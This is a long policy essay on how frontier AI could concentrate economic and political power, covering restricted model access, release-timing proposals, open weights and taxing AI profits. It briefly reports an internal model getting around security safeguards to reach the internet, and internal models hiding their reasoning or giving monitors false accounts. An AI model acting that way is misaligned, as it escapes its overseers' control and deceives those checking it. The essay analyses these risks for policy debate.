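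A catastrophe could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and Drago and Laine expect that a state that taxes AI to fund an income for everyone would risk falling behind states that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in others, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on changing laws and public opinion.

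People might remain comfortable and keep their wealth but lose their say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI has outbid them for land and energy. They also consider a future in which the AI systems themselves end up with the power, which goes beyond a small group keeping the best models. Laine has a similar concern. In a note added to the earlier essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine complains that many readers thought it was about inequality between people, when the main worry was humanity's collective position and whether society could still change.

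Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI gives a rough measure of how much leverage people would lose. Today a general strike would reduce output by far more than the labour share, because most machines need people to run them. In the version of the model where all work is essential to growth, compute and people each add their own output, so a strike by every worker would reduce output by exactly the labour share. If that share were 1%, the owners of the computers would lose so little output that they could withstand the strike almost indefinitely.

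The weakest premise is the first. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet politicians in democracies compete for their votes and spend heavily on them. Votes give people power that doesn't depend on being useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A defender of the leverage argument could reply that pensioners live in states that need workers, and that workers expect to grow old. No democracy has yet had an electorate whose work it didn't need at all.

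### Are oil states a fair comparison?

The closest cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Economists call the poor results in many of these countries the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger version of the same effect on governments.

Their own examples show how much the results vary. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund, while the World Bank estimates that almost three-quarters of the Congo's people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had been ruled by autocrats since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman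 fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Institutions explain part of the difference. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. Oman's rulers may have spent more on their people because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI, which could detect threats early and would not need human soldiers. They therefore think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

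The comparison with oil states understates the danger in some ways. Oil runs out, which gives a government a reason to educate people for other work, and even the richest oil state needs human officials and soldiers. An AI company, unlike an oilfield, can also move at least some of its business to a country with lower taxes.

Still, the oil evidence supports a narrower conclusion than permanent disempowerment. Autocracies and weak democracies should expect trouble, while a strong democracy has a fair chance of avoiding it if its institutions are working before the revenue arrives. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much government revenue comes from taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a share like the one oil provides in Norway or in Saudi Arabia (75%), governments would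 have started to depend on AI as rentier states depend on oil.

### The exclusive-access argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, appeared a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its argument about access runs roughly as follows:

1. The number of projects developing frontier AI will shrink, perhaps to one.
2. These projects will keep their most powerful capabilities from the public and release the rest late.
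3. Inside each project, access will narrow to a few executives or officials.
4. As progress speeds up, a delay of a few months will become an enormous gap in capability.
5. So a few people could have much stronger AI than everyone else, including those who are supposed to restrain them.

Forethought gives three reasons for the shrinking number of projects. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. The first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead. And governments might merge the projects, for security or to pool their compute, as a US congressional commission had already proposed.

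An AI project might cut off most employees' access to models that had become too dangerous, while a chief executive or head of state could demand an exception. Researchers also need strong models to do their jobs today, but if AI did the research, a company would no longer have to give them access, and fewer insiders would know what its models could do.

The predictions have had a mixed record so far. Several developers are still near the top, so rising costs haven't yet reduced the competition. Employees also still have wide access to their companies' models, at least at OpenAI, where researchers use them heavily. But Forethought was right that governments would take a greater interest. The White House framework reportedly limits employees' access to a new model while officials review it, so some officials may briefly be able to use a model that most of the people who developed it can't.

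### What would make a lead last?

The fourth premise is easy to check with arithmetic. If a capability doubles every three months and the public is two months behind, privileged users have about 1.6 times the public's capability. If AI researchers made progress ten times faster, the capability would double about every nine days, and the same two-month delay would give privileged users about 100 times the public's capability.

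That gap could be decisive while it lasted, but it would not be permanent. A follower on the same path reaches the leader's present level two months later, however fast both are moving, and the gap in capability shrinks again when progress slows. But a leader with more compute might pass through each stage faster than its followers and so lengthen its lead.

Otherwise, the leader has to hold its followers back or use its brief advantage to get something they can't get by catching up. Forethought suggests that a leader could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them, and that a government monopoly could create a lead of many years. Several of these methods depend on political help, since a company can't give itself a legal monopoly and a court or legislature can take one away.

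Drago and Laine expect several rival AI powers rather than one lasting leader, because building robots and collecting data from the physical world will slow everyone down. This makes it less likely that one group would control everything, but ordinary people could still lose their leverage, since several rival states could all stop needing their citizens.

New technology has also reversed concentrations of power. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze weapons let a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominate ancient battlefields, until cheaper iron made it possible to arm whole armies and power spread out again. They use the example to show that technology shapes politics, but it also shows that an advantage based on a scarce technology can end when somebody finds a cheaper one.

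### From wealth to political control

A rich company can lobby, fund campaigns and hire former officials. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power. The firm can then use that power to protect its market. The study finds that markets are more concentrated further up the supply chain, so chip suppliers may have more of this power than model developers.

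Control of information could matter as much as money. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates this with an invented company, Apex, whose systems supply a government council with data analysis and advice. The president wants to block Apex's merger with a rival. The council's AI models, all built on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse if the merger fails, and the president's proposal is defeated. Citizens who ask their AI advisers hear that the merger is in the national interest, but most of these advisers are weaker models from the same two companies. The bias is too subtle for less advanced models to detect.

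In this scenario, the access gap gives the leading companies political power because nobody else can check the advice they give the president. The outcome would be different if the president could consult an independent developer with a model nearly as good. At today's pace of progress, even an open-weight model three months behind could probably catch much of the bad advice, but it might not if progress became ten times faster.

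So far, governments have had more power than AI companies, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed. AI companies are also still small relative to the world economy. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, which would be more than $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue is about $67 billion.

But government control is reassuring only if other institutions restrain the government. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but have been less secure against elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power, as in Hungary and Venezuela. Such leaders have needed many people's help, and have had to offer justifications those people would accept. Ghana's military rulers once handed power back because too much of society was dissatisfied with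 them. Davidson fears that a leader with capable enough AI could replace the people whose cooperation used to be necessary.

Courts and elections could also continue to exist but lose much of their effect. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make decisions but rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what existing laws mean. Elections may also come too late, because if technology advanced ten times faster, one four-year term would contain forty years of change at the old pace.

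Critics reply that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, organised opposition and changes of opinion. This is a strong argument against any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause serious social conflict, and the public could lose that conflict. Its timing would matter a great deal, because people have more leverage before AI replaces them than afterwards.

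### Did Mythos change the risk?

This question stopped being hypothetical in April, when Anthropic decided to give Mythos Preview only to approved organisations. A LessWrong post that month, *The policy surrounding Mythos marks an irreversible power shift*, argued that since ChatGPT's release anyone with a few dollars had been able to use the best model, and that this would probably never be true again. Some readers of the Forethought report saw Project Glasswing as an early case of the exclusive access the report had warned about. They thought Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but that a private company was deciding which institutions could defend themselves.

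Others instead saw Project Glasswing as a useful precedent, because the people who maintain important software could repair it before attackers had similar tools. Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* called the programme "the right shape for a response", with independent parties, structured access and tests on real systems before a wider release. Forethought's own recommendations partly support this view. They call for developers to use cyber capabilities for defence first and share them more widely once the most important systems are secure.

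Commenters on the LessWrong post also objected that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 over fears of misuse and then released it in full, and that staff and the military may have had less restricted models all along, so access may never have been fully equal. One commenter welcomed the change because governments can regulate four or so companies more easily than billions of users. Another expected the US government to insist on privileged access and some control, and by June the government had sought both.

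Events since April have mostly weakened the claim of irreversibility. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale nine weeks later, and the public can now use the same underlying model as vetted organisations. The post had said in advance that releasing a restricted version would still fit the trend, and this release does fit it in cybersecurity and biology. But Glasswing had about 200 members by June, including Anthropic's competitors, whereas Forethought's argument concerns a handful of executives. Internal models are a better test of that argument, but outsiders know much less about them.

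### How likely is permanent concentration?

In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power by 2030 at 18%, or 11% with pragmatic countermeasures. Neither figure is a probability of permanence, since a large enough financial loss would count as catastrophic even with no change of government. The experts answered in late 2025, before Mythos, so their answers don't reflect any effect it had on their views.

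Participants expected countermeasures to reduce the risk from centralised power less than some other risks. With countermeasures, the estimate for competition between developers fell by ten percentage points, to 7%, while the estimate for centralised power fell by seven points. One participant called centralised power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it.

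Forethought describes the risk of extreme harm as significant if nobody acts, but thinks countermeasures could make it very low. The leverage argument also depends on when AI can replace nearly all human work, and estimates of that vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked the closely related question of when all occupations would be automated, they gave the same chance for 2116.

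Permanence is also a much stronger claim than long duration. If a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, it has even odds of lasting 34 years. To have even odds of lasting about 700 years, it would need to cut that chance to 0.1%. Regimes have fallen because soldiers changed sides, the economy failed or a ruler died without an accepted successor. Automated armies and workforces might remove the first two dangers. Forethought suggests that rulers could address the third by leaving AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. But those systems would have to keep working as intended for centuries, with nobody left who could correct them.

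## Should the strongest models be released more widely?

Wider release makes it harder for a few companies to keep the advantages of AI to themselves, but it also gives attackers better tools. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by selling its strongest model with the dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic does with Fable. That works as long as the safeguards hold and the model runs on computers the developer controls. This approach doesn't address models that a developer never sells, so several recent proposals would regulate internal models as well.

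In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez (2026) describe a debate between those who fear what criminals and hostile states could do with frontier models and those who fear what a few unelected people could do if nobody else had the models. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both fears legitimate.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that repairing software takes time. Suppose a new model lets attackers find a flaw in a bank's systems within 20 days, and the bank needs 60 days to find and repair it. If both get the model on the same day, the bank is exposed for 40 days. If the bank gets the model 40 days earlier, it finishes the repair just as the attackers find the flaw. Members of Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, which would have been enough in this example.

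A head start helps less against biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus. Leicht expected restrictions on a model with biological risks to last a few weeks longer than restrictions on one with cyber risks. That seems optimistic if the defence is a new vaccine.

Releasing a model too early is also harder to undo than restricting it for too long. A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Customers lose some months of use if a restriction lasts too long, but a dangerous model released too early may do permanent harm.

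Many people in this camp also want democracies to stay ahead of their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and gives this as one reason not to pause development. He thinks the risks depend heavily on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small".

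The people who know most about the dangers work for companies that would gain from limits on their competitors. Asawa and Gonzalez think governments shouldn't take the companies' advice at face value, though they don't accuse these people of bad faith. Outside evaluations only partly solve the problem, because the companies still decide who may examine a model, when, and how much of the result becomes public.

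### The case for openness

Four months after GPT-4's release, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* against a proposal to license the development of frontier models. Howard reasoned that nobody can guarantee an AI model will never do harm, because it is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. To rule out misuse, a government would have to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service. But the few people with the full model would have far more power than everyone else. Others would try to steal it, or seek jobs in the companies and agencies that controlled it. Howard feared that these groups could become more powerful than any state.

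Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, but not how it is developed. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and sometimes pass a safety check first. A person who did harm with a model would be liable, but its maker would not. Amodei disagrees about liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies should be held responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law.

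Howard thought that about $100 million would buy an organisation a powerful model of its own, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Three years later, a new frontier model costs billions. Fewer organisations can therefore build an alternative, which makes restrictions less futile than Howard expected but concentration a bigger worry.

Howard also argued that developing a model can't do harm, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But companies use their models while still developing them. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

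The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers more seriously than Howard did but still thinks centralised control is the wrong answer. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do the most advanced work only if a few companies let them. The example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make that decision.

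Konwinski wants a research commons for AI, modeled on the early internet. Telephone and computer companies had good reason to build closed networks, but researchers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed systems that anyone could use without permission. The AI commons would need enough public, philanthropic and corporate money to give independent scientists compute and access to the best models. It would bring more people into safety research, and Konwinski argues that aviation and medicine became safer because outsiders could find mistakes.

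Konwinski accepts that a commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, and hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards new methods. The smaller budget would still probably leave the commons' own models behind the frontier. The commons would also help scientists much more than it would help a small insurer competing with a large one.

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter calling for wider use of AI models that institutions can download and modify, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). More than 270 had signed by August 3. Some signatories have a commercial interest in this, because every company that runs its own model needs chips, which Nvidia sells, or data centre space, which Microsoft rents out.

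### Altman's warning about too few hands

In an interview on August 23, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he worried about a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He also feared that AI could escape human control, but he thought this fear could itself concentrate control, because frightened people would conclude, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety."

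Altman didn't name anyone, though Wheatley thought he almost certainly meant Amodei. Wheatley also pointed out that OpenAI's own strongest models were still closed. The company had released two open-weight models in 2025, but neither was its best.

Scott's criticism, published the following week, applies to both companies. Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Scott argues that the two letters, despite their seemingly opposite aims, lead to the same two-tier arrangement, in which businesses everywhere would come to depend on AI while a small circle of companies built the strongest systems and helped write the rules for them.

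This exposes a gap in Altman's position. OpenAI can give everyone access to a model and still decide its price, which requests it refuses and when to withdraw it. Wide access protects customers from falling behind a favoured competitor, but it doesn't give them control over the technology.

Altman's disagreement with Amodei was also smaller than it sounded in August. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman agreed within hours, according to *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

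### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for a US law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

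The purpose of the wait is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human understanding what is happening. During that time, people could study the new model while research continued with older ones.

Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

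In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates how much time such waits would gain. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. In the median result, the rule delays AI that can do all AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, but even a five-month delay would give a clerk little time to find another career.

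Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks a safe transition needs many years and an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day wait more harshly, comparing AI developers to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. If dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, six such waits total only 84 days.

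Amodei's rule also doesn't require companies to release their models. A company could finish a model, use it to trade shares during the waiting period, start using it for AI research on day 91 and never sell it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models, so the choice between internal use and public release already matters.

### Patel's amendment

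Patel would add to Amodei's rule the condition that a company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days.

Suppose a company finishes a model on January 1, 2027, and needs 60 days to build the safeguards for a public release. Under Amodei's rule with a 90-day wait, it could use the model for AI research from April 1. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days would start when the company released the model, so it could release the model on March 2 and use it for AI research from May 31. Patel's rule would also bar the company from using the model to build the next one if it never released it.

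Patel's rule would let companies take the time they needed to make a model safe for the public, and releasing a version with safeguards would count as releasing the model. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research once Fable had been public for 90 days. Patel hopes the rule would help developers find faults, show governments what AI can do, reduce racing and stop the leading company from gaining too much power.

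Developers have a growing reason to keep models to themselves, because they use so much AI in their own work. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the hedge fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. If these investor's figures are roughly right, Patel's rule would give Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing models, because it would lose its best research tool if it stopped.

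AdamYedidia, a LessWrong member who had been more sceptical about releasing very powerful models, found most of the argument convincing but doubted that 90 days of public use without incident would show that a model could safely build its successor. A model may answer millions of questions about tax returns without trouble and still cause harm when thousands of copies run experiments in a data centre. Some people who spoke to Mills said the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it, so good behaviour in public may be weak evidence that a model is safe.

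Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands why Patel proposed the rule but fears the incentives would be "too perverse". A company in a close race would be tempted to release too early, because every day it spent on safeguards would delay its next model by a day. A government test before release, which Amodei also proposes, could reduce this danger, but only if officials resisted pressure to hurry.

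The rule would also reduce concentration less than Patel hopes. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to catch up during the waiting period. But other companies then couldn't use the public model for that research either, and it is the work that could put the model's developer furthest ahead. After 90 days, the developer could use the full model to build the next one, while everyone else would still have the version that refuses to do this research.

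Patel's rule also leaves a gap for private business use. A company could reserve its best model for its own insurer or trading desk for as long as it liked, provided it used an older model to build the next one. That condition would discourage companies that want to lead in AI research from doing this.

### Releasing the weights

In a letter responding to Amodei's September essay, Gold asks for a different law, which would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Under it, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day the model went on sale. Models used only for research or inside the company would be exempt.

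The law would end a developer's control over its public models. Any company could host them, so prices would fall towards the cost of the chips, and no developer could cut off a customer that had become a competitor. Gold also expects the law to slow development. That is plausible, because a developer that can't charge much for one model has less to spend on the next.

But the law would remove the barrier between Fable and Mythos, because anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the classifiers that check each exchange. Anthropic could train the model to refuse, but Asawa and Gonzalez note that nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on open-weight models after release.

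The exemption for internal models creates a second problem. Under Gold's law, a company would lose much of the profit from selling its best model but none of the profit from using it privately. If the company could earn more by selling products made with the model than by selling the model itself, it would have a new reason not to release the model at all. Gold's law would work better combined with Patel's, which would make it costly to keep the model internal. But the dangerous abilities would then become public sooner.

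### Reporting what companies have

Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Anthropic had long supported required assessments for models on sale, so covering internal models is a significant extension. Lifland also supports this extension.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 covers danger but not economic advantage, so a company doesn't have to report that its internal model is much better than its public one at legal or financial work.

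The European Union's AI Act applies most of its duties on general-purpose models when a company puts a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the act exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, should always meet the relevant obligations. Companies and regulators could therefore dispute whether the duties apply to a frontier model that a company uses every day but never sells.

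A more useful rule for measuring concentration would require each developer to report how its best internal model and its best public model score on the same tests. Regulators could then see whether the gap was growing. Companies would object that the scores help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for removing information from METR's published assessment. Developers could send the scores to a regulator in confidence, but then customers wouldn't know how far behind they were. Reporting alone wouldn't close the gap in either case, so the regulator would need a further power, such as demanding a release date.

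### Published criteria and a right of appeal

If vetted access continues, governments could at least make it fairer with rules that state who qualifies and why, set a deadline for decisions, require reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic publishes the criteria for its security programme but offers no outside appeal, and the White House has kept its framework for selecting trusted partners private.

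Asawa and Gonzalez want part of this for researchers. They argue that outside access isn't impartial if the companies choose the researchers, decide what they may study and can remove them at any time. They compare AI to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and independent scientists help decide whether it works. They want permanent nonprofit institutions, funded by governments, companies and philanthropists, whose staff could examine models securely and advise officials. This resembles the commons proposed by Konwinski, who commented on a draft of their essay.

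Amodei thinks governments should be able to block both the release and internal use of dangerous models, but only through "a well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. He doesn't propose a similar process for customers whom a company turns away.

The main difficulty with appeals is that they take time. If a small bank was refused access in April and won its appeal in August, it would get Mythos Preview two months after Fable 5 had gone on sale. Appeals would have to be decided within days or weeks to help much. Attackers can also learn from detailed criteria what to fake, and an appeal body might let in an applicant whom the developer had good reason to distrust. Fair rules would limit favouritism among outsiders, but they wouldn't affect what a company does with its own internal models.

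### Reducing the need for restrictions

Leicht's remedies address the reasons access becomes scarce, starting with stronger defences. If laboratories screened orders for dangerous biological material and companies fixed their software faster, developers would have less reason to hold models back. Howard suggested something similar in 2023, so this is one of the few measures that people on both sides support. But many of these defences take years to build, while new models arrive every few months.

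Leicht also wants developers to make distillation harder through better monitoring, before governments impose cruder limits on who may buy access.

More data centres would relieve the shortage of compute. Leicht thinks each additional chip this year makes it more likely that many people will have good access in three years. Whether it does depends on who gets the chips. If 70% of a developer's new compute also went to its own research and internal use, 1,000 additional chips would leave only 300 for customers. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research. Such a cap could leave more for customers, although its purpose is safety.

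Leicht proposes that US allies offer American companies cheap or guaranteed energy for data centres on their territory in exchange for contracts promising permanent access to the companies' frontier models. If a company broke its promise, the country could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive building it couldn't use. If the US government tried to restrict access, the companies would have a financial reason to lobby against it.

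The June order barring foreigners from Fable 5 shows how limited this protection might be. No contract with an ally could have made that order illegal. The host country could have threatened to cut off the power, but it would have lost the use of the data centre too. The threat is more credible in a long dispute than in one that lasts 19 days. Hosting models in more countries also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from, so Leicht wants the host countries to improve their security first. Poorer countries with little energy to offer would gain nothing from the exchange.

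| Proposal | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | More time to study the model | Slows the leader but requires no release |
| Public release before AI research | May lead companies to hurry their safeguards | Reduces secret leads, but not in AI research if public models refuse it |
| Open weights for every public model | Makes it worse | Breaks control of public models and encourages companies to keep others internal |
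| Reports on internal models | Warns officials earlier | Reveals the gap but doesn't close it |
| Published criteria and appeals | Little change if vetting stays strict | Limits favouritism among outsiders only |
| Stronger defences | Reduces it | Removes one reason for restrictions |
| More data centres | None | Helps if owners sell the extra capacity |
| Data centres abroad in return for access | More places to steal weights from | Helps the host countries |

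### Can a rule separate dangerous abilities from ordinary ones?

A rule could combine several of these ideas. Once a developer gave a model to approved customers, it would have to offer the same model to the public within a fixed time, and could block only the abilities that a regulator had listed as dangerous. The regulator would publish the list and review it regularly. A developer couldn't cite a cybersecurity risk to justify withholding a model that is also better at insurance work.

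Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos suggests that such a rule could work for most of the economy, because insurers, law firms and accountants rarely need the abilities that Anthropic blocks. A 90-day deadline would also have been realistic this year, since the public got a model of Mythos Preview's class after nine weeks.

Separating dangerous abilities from ordinary economic ones works less well where useful and dangerous work look alike, which is why Fable blocks some harmless programming. A biologist designing a drug may need the same knowledge as someone designing a weapon, so a rule would still have to let someone decide which of these users to trust.

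Safeguards also fail, as some of Fable 5's did within days of its release. Howard was right that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, but a regulator doesn't need that guarantee. It can ask whether the public version makes a serious attack much easier than it already was, and require the developer to switch off any ability that later turns out to do so. The developer can do that only while it hosts the model, so the rule would have to treat open-weight models differently.

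AI research is the hardest ability to classify because the same skill that helps a hospital adapt a model to its records also helps a developer build a more powerful one. It is also where a short lead could grow fastest. Listing AI research as dangerous would protect the leading companies from competition, but leaving it off would give every rival, including hostile states, a better tool for building the next model. A regulator could instead block the most advanced research for everyone, including the developer's own staff, which would remove the access gap but also much of the reason to build the model. Amodei's waiting period imposes such a block for 60 to 90 days.

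## If access stays narrow, how could the gains be shared?

Governments could share the money made from the best models without widening access to them, by taxing the profits or giving everyone a share of the companies. The laws passed so far do little of either. A 25% tax on $1 trillion of AI profit would pay each American about $735 a year. That is far less than a salary, and competition combined with tax avoidance could reduce it to a tenth of that amount.

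### Who owns the gains now

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Both companies sell competing AI, and both were among Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. Together they had invested about $51 billion and had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion, more than three times what the public offering was set to raise.

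Amazon and Google also earn money from Anthropic in ways that don't depend on owning its shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. The big cloud companies also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through them, and those sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of what customers pay for Claude therefore goes to Amazon and Google before Anthropic makes any profit.

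OpenAI is still private, and its latest target valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, though later funding may have changed those stakes. Google's AI division belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly for two decades.

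Anthropic's IPO let anyone with a brokerage account own part of the company. Anthropic sold the public 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about 8% of its outstanding stock. It sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, most of them its suppliers. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales and will spend some of it on compute. The money could help Anthropic stay ahead.

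The new shareholders also bought late, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. That price already reflected very large expected profits, so someone who bought at $83 gains only if Anthropic does better than investors in November expected.

### Why shares bring neither control nor access

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share that gives them a majority of the general vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to elect the other three. Public shareholders can decide a vote only if no majority of the founders agrees, because the special share then follows the public vote. Amazon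 and Google have no say in the general vote.

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that this structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns. It also leaves decisions about access with a small group, whether or not the public buys shares.

A share in an AI company is a claim on its profits, and the directors decide whether to pay any out as dividends. Owning shares doesn't entitle anyone to use the company's products, so a hospital with a million Anthropic shares would still have to apply for vetted access.

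### Most families own little stock

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest tenth of American households owned 88% of the shares and mutual funds that households held outside pensions and retirement accounts, according to the latest Federal Reserve figures. The poorer half owned 0.6%. Liverance (2026) calculates in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* that the richest tenth would still own about 82% if retirement accounts were included.

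Suppose AI raised the value of the stocks in the first measure by $1 trillion and each household gained in proportion to what it owns. The top tenth, about 13 million households, would gain an average of roughly $66,000 each, while the 67 million households in the bottom half would average about $90.

About 56% of families own some stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, but only 19% own shares directly. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports a median direct holding of $30,000 and a mean of $524,300. At a 4% annual return, $30,000 yields $1,200 a year. A claims clerk who earned $60,000 would need $1.5 million in shares to replace that salary at the same return.

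These figures don't show that AI has already made incomes less equal. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality fell slightly between the two surveys. The 2025 survey measured 2024 income, before today's strongest models existed.

### What each remedy would redistribute

| Remedy | What it redistributes | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|
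| Taxes on capital or AI profits | Income | Ordinary corporate income tax |
| Public wealth fund | Ownership, and income if it pays dividends | Alaska's oil fund |
| Windfall clause | Income | None; companies would sign voluntarily |
| Public compute | Access | California's plan for a public computing cluster |
| Collective bargaining over data | Bargaining power and income | Canada's and Australia's laws on payment for news |
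| Duty to supply rivals | Access and bargaining power | EU Digital Markets Act |

### What a tax could pay each person

Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue from models to the government for redistribution. A 3% levy on Anthropic's current revenue of about $67 billion a year would raise about $2 billion a year, or about $6 for each of 340 million Americans.

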